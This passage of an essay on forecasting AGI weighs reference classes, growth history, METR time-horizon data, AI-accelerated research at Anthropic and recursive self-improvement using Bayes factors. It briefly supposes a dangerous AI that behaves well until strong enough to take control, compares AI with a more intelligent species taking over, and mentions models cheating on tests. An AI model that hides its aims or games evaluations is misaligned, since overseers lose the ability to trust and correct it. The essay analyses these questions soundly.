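Even the full range is too narrow, because it assumes that the model has the right form. Roodman tested the model by fitting it to data up to a given date and comparing its simulations with what happened next. World output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations from 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicted.

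Davidson attributes the recent shortfall to the end of a feedback loop. Until about 1880, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and the loop broke. AI systems that could replace human workers would restore the loop, because people could use extra output to build more of them. He therefore trusts the long-run models only for a world that already has such systems.

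The long history can therefore answer the objection that 30% growth is unthinkable, but it gives little independent evidence about when AGI will arrive. Davidson put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that such growth would then follow at more than one third, which gives an overall chance of more than 10%. He allowed for bottlenecks such as regulation, scarce materials and a few essential tasks that nobody manages to automate. He also thought explosive growth was unlikely before about 2040 because economic statistics showed no sign of it.

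### One curve or a few jumps?

The long-run record of gross world product (GWP) is only as reliable as its ancient figures. Most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, so GWP estimates for early periods are mostly population estimates multiplied by a constant. Roodman's starting figure of $1.6 billion is four million people at $400 each.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined where such estimates come from. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer argued that the economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this was part of a much older trend. A single jump in the growth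 rate fits the evidence at least as well.

A commenter who had reviewed a draft agreed that the ancient data are poor. Estimates of the population in 1 AD could easily be off by a factor of 1.5, and an error that large could remove the apparent speed-up between then and 1500. But the commenter thought that if we discard bad data, we should fall back on our priors, and that these favour steady acceleration. The commenter's reasons were that a single curve has fewer parameters than three separate eras of constant growth, and that growth has kept accelerating since 1500, where the data are best. Another commenter gave the number of parameters little weight because there are convincing accounts of particular events that caused sudden changes.

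The commenters also disputed what the hypothesis should be. Suppose that

growth rate = a × GWP^B

where a is a constant. Kremer's version has B = 1, and ordinary exponential growth has B = 0. One reply to Garfinkel pointed out that any B above 0 leads to infinity, and estimated B at about 0.55. With that value, each doubling of the economy takes about two thirds as long as the one before. The last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Doublings of 19, 13, 9 and 6 years and so on add up to about 60 years, so output would become infinite around 2060.

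Kremer had better evidence for the feedback loop than the ancient totals. He compared five regions that had been isolated from each other, and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120. However, Eurasia may have ranked first partly because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

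In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky called the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems fair, and someone who thinks past growth came in jumps can still expect another jump. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, divided growth into a slow and a fast mode and used data since 10,000 BC to predict a switch to the fast mode around 2150.

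The same growth figures can support very different forecasts, depending on the pattern we assume. The world economy's annual growth rate has risen tenfold twice in about 12,000 years. If such rises come at random, the chance of another by 2100 is about 1%. But the rise from 0.03% to 0.3% took about 6,400 years, and the next, to 3%, took only about 500. If the wait had shrunk in the same proportion again, growth would have reached 30% around 1940.

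The newer case for rapid growth relies less on ancient economic data. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* reports that Davidson expects human-level AI to put billions of virtual researchers to work on improving AI. The opposing case is that constraints on growth could leave plenty of paid work for people, however sophisticated the technology becomes. Both sides are now arguing about AI itself, and historical growth data can't settle that argument.

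### Earlier predictions about AI

A more direct comparison is with earlier AI forecasters, who were often confident and wrong. Sceptics conclude that today's forecasters are probably wrong too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would bring about an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

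Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for Open Philanthropy, traced the famous predictions about AI to their sources. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much there was. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services.

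A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article's other mistakes make his denial more credible. It misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation".

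A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better sample than the famous quotations. Asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence, about 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Most did not expect success soon, and the largest group has been right so far.

The record of past AI forecasts contains few independent cases, and is closer to one burst of over-optimism than to a long series of false alarms. According to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after 1973. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was about commercial programs for narrow tasks. He found that about 70% of the forecasts in one widely used collection came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one interviewer's contacts in 2011 and 2012.

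*AI prediction case study 1*, on the 1956 Dartmouth conference, warns that hindsight can make the early forecasters look more foolish than they were. Muehlhauser was not confident that the critics of the time would have persuaded him.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecast dates for particular tasks with the dates when AI first managed them. AI wrote simple sorting programs in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast. But it had still not learned to fold laundry as well as the best humans, which forecasters had expected by about 2021. The journalist Dylan Matthews admits to a larger mistake in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). He recalls thinking that acquaintances who staked their careers on AI were making a bad bet, but it succeeded beyond anything he had imagined. A comparison that counts the failures of 1957 should count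 these cases too.

Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses the same history to argue that sixty years without such an explosion should make us sceptical. But the explosion would start only after machines became better than people at designing machines. Until then we would see no explosion whether or not Good was right about the mechanism, so its absence has a Bayes factor close to 1 for the mechanism, although it does show that his dates were wrong.

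### Failed prophecies

People have predicted the end of the world, or its perfection, throughout history. Andreessen puts arguments for existential risk in this class when he calls them religious speculation. Karnofsky describes a broader argument that many people claim their own cause is hugely important, and most of them must be wrong. Nobody has counted the cases, but there are many, and the base rate of success is close to zero.

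The base rate for predictions of human extinction is zero, but it doesn't help us judge how great the danger was, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. Failed predictions of utopia and of lesser disasters don't have this flaw, and they justify a low prior for a stranger's claim when we know nothing else about it.

Karnofsky responds by asking whether the claim has better arguments or more trustworthy supporters than other extraordinary claims. That is reasonable, but people who make such claims tend to think their own arguments are better. The comparison is most useful as a reason to check even persuasive arguments more carefully.

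### Electricity or a new species

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they call AI a "normal" technology but do not mean that its impact will be small. They object to utopian and dystopian forecasts because both tend to treat AI as a separate species.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into three stages. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, illustrates them with language models: building a better model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. The paper classifies most recent progress in generative AI as invention. Diffusion depends on organisations and habits, which change slowly, so Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

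The class contains only a few technologies as important as electricity. It is also better evidence about how fast AI will spread through the economy than about when somebody will invent AGI or what AGI will be able to do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer "this is continuous with past technologies" from "impacts arrive gradually". The impacts could be gradual at first and still end up unlike those of past technologies.

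Another critic argues in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines did that too. The critic suspects that the two sides are closer than the phrase "normal technology" suggests, since Narayanan seems to expect a gradual path to something like AGI within a few decades.

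People who fear a loss of human control often prefer to compare AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species, usually humans. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends largely on our decisions. Roodman also suggests that the rise of AI could continue what began with "talkative, toolmaking apes".

There is essentially one case of a species with human-like intelligence taking over. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 before any cases and 2/3 after one takeover, so the 2/3 comes almost entirely from the rule. The comparison is also imperfect because humans design, train and test AI, while chimpanzees did none of this to us. It is good evidence that greater intelligence can bring power over others, but very weak evidence about how often it will.

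### How far the choice moves the answer

| Comparison | Cases | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Growth since 1870 | 15 decades, one economy | Explosive growth by 2100 is far below 1% |
| Growth since 10,000 BCE, as one curve | One history | Explosive growth around 2043 |
| The same growth, as random jumps | Two | About 1% by 2100 |
| Forecasts of human-level AI, 1957–1973 | Mostly one generation of researchers | AI takes decades longer than enthusiasts say |
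| Prophecies of doom or utopia | Very many, uncounted | The claim is almost certainly false |
| Technologies such as electricity | A handful | Large effects, spread over decades |
| A more intelligent species | One | Humans could lose control |

People use these comparisons to answer different questions, which is one reason they talk past each other. Electricity is a guide to the speed of change, while the chimpanzee comparison is about who ends up in charge, so a person could consistently accept both.

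When forecasts address the same question, the choice of reference class matters more than any calculation that follows. In an email reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, Karnofsky said that arguments for transformative AI arriving after 2100, including those from reference classes, were "reasonably close to nonexistent". He could not see how anyone would put the chance of its arrival this century below about one third. But Davidson's estimate, based on past effort, was only 20% for AGI by 2100, so someone who trusts that comparison more than the detailed evidence can easily go below one third.

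### The trouble with the "outside view"

Forecasters often call reasoning from reference classes the "outside view" and reasoning from the details of a case the "inside view". The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks these labels do more harm than good. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed methods he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He made a similar list for the inside view, and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both.

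Kokotajlo's main complaint was that people credit other methods with the good reputation of reference classes without good evidence that those methods work. Studies of forecasting support using many closely similar cases, but they don't support calling AI unlikely "on the outside view" because it sounds weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He called a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy, and by that standard most of the comparisons in the table are analogies.

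Kokotajlo recommended that people stop using "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method instead. A reviewer on LessWrong agreed that people should be more specific but rejected a ban, because many useful words are also often misused. The reviewer had also seen the advice make conversations worse. Kokotajlo stood by his recommendation and said the disagreement was about how the advice worked in practice, where he had heard reports of it both helping and hurting. Another reader kept the terms to mark a real difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms, which is close to the difference between meta-level and object-level reasoning.

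### "But AI is different"

Sceptics make the opposite charge, that believers in AI risk reject every reference class by declaring AI unlike anything before it. If someone points out that technologies spread slowly, believers reply that a superintelligence would remove the obstacles. If someone points out that people have always kept control of their machines, they reply that no earlier machine could outthink people. Sceptics object that because the future system is hypothetical, believers can give it whatever properties they need, so no evidence about present systems can count against their claim.

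The sceptics also doubt that anyone can predict AI's effects from first principles. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists still disagree about how much the internet added to output, even though both have full records of what happened.

This is a good criticism of people who say only that AI is different, but not of those who name the difference and say what follows from it. Davidson, for example, accepts that research has not sped up growth over the past century, but argues that AI able to replace workers would restore the loop that operated before 1880. He is saying both that this time is different and that an old pattern would return. Critics can challenge his argument on specific points by asking whether AI could replace workers or whether that loop drove earlier growth.

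Sceptics can also protect their view from evidence. If they answer every new AI capability by remarking that people said the same about electricity, no observation could change their choice of reference class.

### Choosing cases before knowing the answer

Someone who picks a reference class after seeing its base rate can choose one that gives the prior they want. To prevent this, an evaluator can first write down what makes a case relevant, then collect every case that qualifies, including the unremarkable ones. Davidson did something similar when he allowed for the failed projects missing from his list of ambitious technologies.

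It also helps to use several classes and give each a weight. Suppose someone is 90% confident that growth since 1870 is the right guide, which implies almost no chance of an explosion by 2100, and gives the other 10% to Roodman's curve, on which an explosion by then is nearly certain. Her overall probability is close to 10%. To get below 1%, she would have to be more than 99% sure that Roodman's curve is the wrong guide. Its poor predictions since 1990 are a reason to lower its weight, but hardly by that much. Likewise, someone who favours the curve but gives modern growth a weight of 25% can't reach an overall probability of 90%.

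Someone who thinks a reference class doesn't apply to AI should name the feature that sets AI apart and explain why it affects the outcome. For example, "AI can do research" is a relevant difference from electricity if the question is about growth. She should also say what she would expect to see if she were wrong, such as systems that do well on research tasks while discoveries come no faster.

Finally, she can ask what each class would have led people to expect before past changes. Someone in 1700 who trusted the range of past growth rates would have ruled out the growth rate of 1900. Davidson uses this example to answer the objection that 30% growth is far above any rate on record. But by his dates, the last tenfold rise in the growth rate took five centuries, and another by 2100 would have to happen much faster.

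The test should include changes that people expected but that never happened. Von Foerster's curve fitted nearly two thousand years of population figures, but it failed within a decade of publication because people began to have fewer children. A forecaster who asked why population was growing, and whether the cause would last, would have been more likely to predict this than one who only looked at the fit.

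## Weighing arguments and evidence about AI itself

A forecaster has to examine AI systems themselves to learn why a trend in AI is rising and whether its cause will last. Davidson's count of failed years left the systems out. Allowing for recent progress with a made-up Bayes factor of ten raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to about 21%. To replace the made-up factor, a forecaster has to compare how probable each piece of evidence would be if AGI were going to arrive by 2036 with how probable it would be otherwise.

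Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, gives the example of deciding whether someone called Molly is cheating. A card on the floor and a mirror are both evidence that she is, and the card is about twice as strong. Her watch isn't evidence either way, because she would be equally likely to wear one whether or not she was cheating. The watch is still consistent with cheating, and people often present consistency as support. Rapid progress in AI is consistent with AGI by 2036, but also with AGI in 2045.

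The probability of the evidence is harder to estimate under "no AGI by 2036", because that hypothesis covers very different futures. If AGI is coming in 2040, AI in 2026 should look much as it would if AGI were coming in 2035. If AGI is centuries away, today's systems ought to look worse. The forecaster has to average over these futures, weighting each by how likely she thought it was. Her factor therefore depends partly on her prior, and two careful people can get different factors from the same test result.

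### How strong can an argument be?

MacAskill's benchmark for weak evidence was a clinical trial with p = 0.05. A useless drug would produce a result at least this striking 5% of the time, but MacAskill notes that under reasonable assumptions the Bayes factor is only about 3, not 20. Suppose the trial is large enough to give an effective drug an 80% chance of passing the 5% threshold. A result with p between 0.04 and 0.05 would then occur in 1% of trials of a useless drug and about 2.7% of trials of an effective one. Most trials of an effective drug would give a clearer result, so a borderline result is only weak evidence that the drug works.

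MacAskill gave arguments for a decisive century little more weight than a single trial that multiplies the odds by about three, because they use no data, rarely extend a trend and don't rest on well-understood mechanisms, and few outside critics had examined them closely. He thought they needed to multiply the odds by about 10 million, which would take about fifteen independent trials of that strength.

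Mark Xu argued in *Strong Evidence is Common* that people often get evidence that shifts the odds of a claim by a factor of millions. Someone once asked his name and he said "Mark Xu". The prior odds that a given person has that name are at best about 1 to a million, but afterwards the listener would probably have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that it was the name on his driving licence. His answer had therefore shifted the odds by a factor of 20 million.

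As with the witness who reported a numbered ball, the factor is so large because there were a vast number of possible false answers. Xu also knew his own name and had no reason to lie about it. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody, gives an example where these conditions don't hold. A man was asked whether he was evil and said "no", but the factor was less than 2 because evil people say "no" too. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the same answer was fairly strong evidence that he spoke English.

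Xu's lesson therefore applies when the evidence would be very surprising if the claim were false, as with a direct report from someone who knows, while MacAskill's applies when the same argument or observation could easily have turned up even if the claim were false. Forecasts about AI involve both kinds of evidence. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it gives a model six attempts at each task, and that several people check any attempt that looks like cheating. Its results are very strong evidence that a model can do those tasks, but the ability to do them is much weaker evidence that AGI will arrive by 2036. However sure we are that a model can debug a large program, the test results can't be stronger evidence for AGI by 2036 than the ability itself is.

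The evidence about AGI's arrival is still better than the kind MacAskill was discounting, because it includes data and trends. His comparison fits arguments about value lock-in or extinction more closely.

### The length of the tasks AI can do

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

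GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it didn't have an even chance on every task near its horizon.

METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months, or grown eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. If the horizon kept doubling at that rate from 16 hours, it would reach about 2,000 hours, or a working year, after seven doublings, which would take 28 months.

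On 20 November 2026 METR published an update that used much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

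Newsroom America gives a plausible reason for the difference. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards success during training. This works best where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. So the method behind the trend may not work for everything that AGI would have to do. Kapoor, who compares AI with electricity, said he wasn't surprised by the weaker results on open-ended tasks.

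Critics have also questioned the curve itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. The tenfold rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the tenfold rise from 30 minutes to five hours. This undermines the early part of the trend more than the recent part, because difficulty does rise steadily with length beyond 30 minutes.

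*How to game the METR plot* argues that the fitted curve makes a steady exponential trend almost inevitable. The test had few tasks of two to four hours, so a new model that solved one more of them would stay on the line, and METR mostly added models that it expected to push the frontier. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks. Its new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, although the trend looked slightly different. This is somewhat reassuring, but the new tasks were of the same general type.

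The more serious problem is that test tasks differ from jobs. METR says that an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people whose working times are used to measure task length start with little context, like new employees. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

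Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than in an extension of METR's chart or in the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam thinks test designers favour clean tasks because they need to mark them automatically. Four months is a short period, and he used little or no data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it had released less detail. But his data are closer to the work that AGI would have to do than any test is.

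The factor by which the trend should multiply the odds of AGI by 2036 can be estimated roughly from a few guesses. Suppose progress this fast by 2026 had a 70% chance if AGI is coming by 2036, a 50% chance if it is coming between 2037 and 2060, and a 10% chance if it is coming later or never. On Davidson's calendar-year prior, if AGI hasn't arrived by 2036, it has only about a 6% chance of arriving by 2060. The chance of such fast progress without AGI by 2036 is then 0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 10%, or about 12%. Dividing 70% by this gives a factor of nearly 6. Someone who gives the 2037–2060 period half of the remaining probability would get a 30% chance and a factor of 2.3. Lowering the 10% guess to 5% would raise the factor on Davidson's prior to about 9. A range of 2 to 9 is therefore defensible.

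The weak results on judgement count slightly against AGI by 2036. With up to ten years left, we would expect such weaknesses in 2026 either way, perhaps with 85% probability if AGI arrives by 2036 and 95% if it doesn't. That gives a factor of about 0.9. Naam's data are stronger evidence against AGI by 2036. If slow growth on real work was 50% likely with AGI by that date and 80% likely without it, the factor is about 0.6. A reader who thinks four months is too short to reveal a trend could put it at 0.9.

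### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI is close to doing all research, it should already be speeding some of it up. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks, including results from unreleased models, and interview its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

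The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a measurement by METR, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the speedup. It attributed most of the speedup to AI, although people still directed the work and mostly used AI as an assistant.

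Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. METR's broader range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3, and its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up was very uncertain. METR saw nothing likely to hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in that finding.

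Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up might help others go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, so the cuts should lower our confidence in the figure but not make us suspect that Anthropic chose it.

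Companies' own figures are higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a roughly fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for an earlier model, and an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day. If everyone were 12 times as productive at the work that limits progress, the company would be moving much more than twice as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and one person's speed isn't the company's. The polls should get a factor between 1 and 1.3, because enthusiastic staff would give high figures in either case.

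The measured doubling is better evidence. It might have had a 50% chance of appearing by late 2026 if AGI is coming by 2036 and a 12–25% chance otherwise, which gives a Bayes factor of 2 to 4.

### Recursive self-improvement

A speed-up of this kind matters more if it leads to further speed-ups, as Good expected when he predicted an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad rejected Good's argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) because it requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. He considered this an extraordinary claim and held that its supporters had not given the evidence it needs.

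Thorstad's main reason was that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at a steady rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He added that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, that chips will run into physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example at chess.

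Part of this case is about the prior. Someone who started with a low prior because the claim is extraordinary shouldn't lower her estimate again for the same reason. The rest is about mechanisms, which economists can try to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues agree that Good's conclusion doesn't follow, since diminishing returns or a bottleneck could stop the process. They work out what it would take for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% improvement in the algorithms produces, after one pass through this loop, a further improvement of more than 1%.

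Their estimate multiplies three numbers:

- *Return to research.* Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the people and computing power devoted to research have also roughly tripled. Each 1% of additional research effort therefore brings about 1% more efficiency.
- *Effect of efficiency on capability.* Multiplying efficiency by ten raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 15 points, which corresponds to 6.5 in their formula.
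- *Effect of capability on research.* Reports from engineers suggest that each additional point on the index has made AI research about 9% more productive.

The product is 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6. A 1% improvement leads to a further 0.6%, then about 0.35%, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4%. So feedback can more than double the pace of progress without becoming self-sustaining, and the doubling at Anthropic doesn't show that an explosion has begun. An explosion would require each point to add at least 15% to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure has been rising.

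Thorstad's critics can use this to answer two of his points. The return to research is estimated from years when ideas were already getting harder to find, so the calculation already includes that difficulty. It also includes the modest gains from computing power, since the index rises by a fixed number of points each time efficiency multiplies by a given factor. Neither point rules out an explosion if AI adds enough to research.

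Bottlenecks are a better objection. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which total compute is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. If both use the same amount at the start, cutting one to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall. It might also be narrow, because AI could become excellent at improving algorithms while other abilities AGI would need improve much more slowly. We would expect METR's results on judgement if progress were narrow, but we might see them at this stage even if it weren't.

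*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for delay. Its model depends on how strongly AI improves research, how quickly further improvement gets harder, and how long a gain takes to lead to better research. Even a strong feedback loop would produce little by 2036 if each cycle took years.

The estimate of 0.6 is fragile. One of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues list puts the growth in efficiency at tenfold a year, not threefold. With tenfold growth and the other numbers unchanged, the product would be about 1.2, and acceleration would sustain itself. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models rose 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research, and with it the product. The 9% comes from engineers' reports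 of their own productivity, the same type of evidence that METR found weak.

This argument deserves a factor between about 0.8 and 1.3 for AGI by 2036. Good's original version adds almost no evidence, since he could have written it whether or not the loop was strong enough, and the measurements don't settle whether it is. Thorstad's objections are stronger against an explosion after AGI exists, so they affect the later links of Karnofsky's chain more than the date of AGI.

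### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the highest factor for each of these items would give about 50, but that would be a mistake because much of the evidence has a common cause. Hearing Xu give his name to one person is worth a factor of millions, but hearing him repeat it to someone else adds very little, because whatever might have made the first answer false would probably make the second false too. Similarly, once we know that AI is very good at long coding tasks, it is not surprising that it helps people whose job is largely coding. METR produced the time horizons and the assessment of Anthropic, and the lead author of the paper on feedback loops works there, so a mistaken assumption at METR could affect all three.

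The remedy for double-counting evidence is to ask how much each item adds for someone who already knows the others. Suppose AI already does long coding tasks. The chance of measuring a doubling in the pace of research might then be 60% if AGI is coming by 2036 and 30–50% if it isn't. The doubling's Bayes factor would be 1.2–2, down from 2–4 when considered alone.

| Evidence in late 2026 | Direction | Factor alone | Factor given the rows above |
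|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons double about every four months | For | 2–9 | 2–9 |
| Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before | For | 2–4 | 1.2–2 |
| Staff report being up to 12 times as productive | For | 1–1.3 | About 1 |
| Feedback loop of about 0.6, apparently rising | Unclear | 0.8–1.3 | About 1 |
| Models do poorly on tasks that need judgement | Against | 0.8–0.95 | 0.8–0.95 |
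| Slower progress on real work at OpenAI | Against | 0.5–0.9 | 0.6–0.9 |

Multiplying the last column gives a combined factor between about 1 and 15, with a middle value of about 4. The ranges are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how much difference it makes. The combined factor is meant for a prior like Davidson's, which ignores the state of AI. Someone who starts from a probability that already reflects recent progress, such as one from a 2026 survey of experts, has to leave out any evidence the experts already knew.

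### Arguments that people went looking for

Evidence can also mislead because of how it reached us. In a 2023 essay explaining his scepticism about existential risk from AI, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that a small community of clever people had spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while nobody had put comparable effort into finding arguments that it isn't. A newcomer reading the existing arguments will therefore find the case for danger better developed, whether or not AI is dangerous.

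Hearing only about successful arguments can make them much weaker evidence. Suppose that one attempt to build a persuasive argument for a claim succeeds half the time if the claim is true and a tenth of the time if it is false. A persuasive argument from a single attempt then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 5. But if twenty people try independently and we hear only about the successes, at least one attempt will succeed almost always if the claim is true and about 88% of the time if it is false, so the factor falls to about 1.1. The reader can partly correct for this by asking how many people tried and what happened to the arguments that failed.

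Sempere's point doesn't show that an argument is wrong, and it also applies to sceptics, who search for weaknesses in AI forecasts and publish the ones they find.

Measurements are also subject to selection. METR's early tasks were mostly ones that a computer could mark, which left out much of what people do at work. Judging Anthropic's pace from public models alone leaves out the unreleased ones, which make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change in pace. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could make that argument from the public models alone.

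### Predictions that failed, and theories that can't

Failed predictions from both sides belong in the calculation, because someone who remembers only the predictions that came true, or only those that failed, will get the factor wrong. Naam's data count against forecasters who expected AI to be doing much longer stretches of real research by now. But Mowshowitz reports that the speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected, so the same scenario was too fast on one measure and too slow on another. He adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The report moved many people towards earlier dates for advanced AI.

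A theory that fits every outcome is harder to test. Some people argue that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to take control. If so, good behaviour is about equally likely from a safe system and a dangerous one, and has a Bayes factor near 1. This position is legitimate, but people who hold it can't also count good behaviour as evidence of cunning. They need to name some other observation that would reassure them, such as a reliable inspection showing that a system's aims are safe. Sceptics who respond to every new ability by comparing AI to electricity also need to name an observation that would worry them.

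Both sides can do this by assigning probabilities before a result comes in. METR's failed test of judgement would be a good example to use. Suppose a forecaster thinks that if AGI is coming by 2036, there is a 70% chance that AI will design a test METR's staff find useful by the end of 2028, and that if AGI isn't coming by 2036, the chance is 35%. If AI designs such a test in time, her odds of AGI by 2036 double. If it doesn't, she multiplies her odds by 30/65, or about 0.46, which lowers her estimate about as much as success would have raised it.

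## What other people's estimates are worth

The Bayes factors in the last table are judgements, and other careful people have judged the same evidence differently. Suppose someone works through it all and arrives at a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, then hears that a colleague who has read the same studies puts it at 40%. She has learned nothing new about AI systems, but she now knows that a sensible person can arrive at a probability four times hers. She has to decide how much to change her estimate in response.

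### The case for meeting in the middle

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argued that it should move her about halfway. Lewis was writing about epistemic peers, people who are as well informed as you, reason as well, and are therefore as likely to be right. He thought your own conviction should count for no more than one other peer's, and for less than that of people who know more than you.

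Nearly everyone accepts a mild version of this. If you believe the bins go out on Thursday, but on Tuesday you see that all your neighbours have put theirs out, you should doubt your memory.

Lewis's argument for the strong version starts with two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they tell each other everything they have noticed, Adam is still 80% confident and Beatrice 40%. Oliver hasn't seen the tree and knows only their estimates and that they are equally good judges, so he should say 60%.

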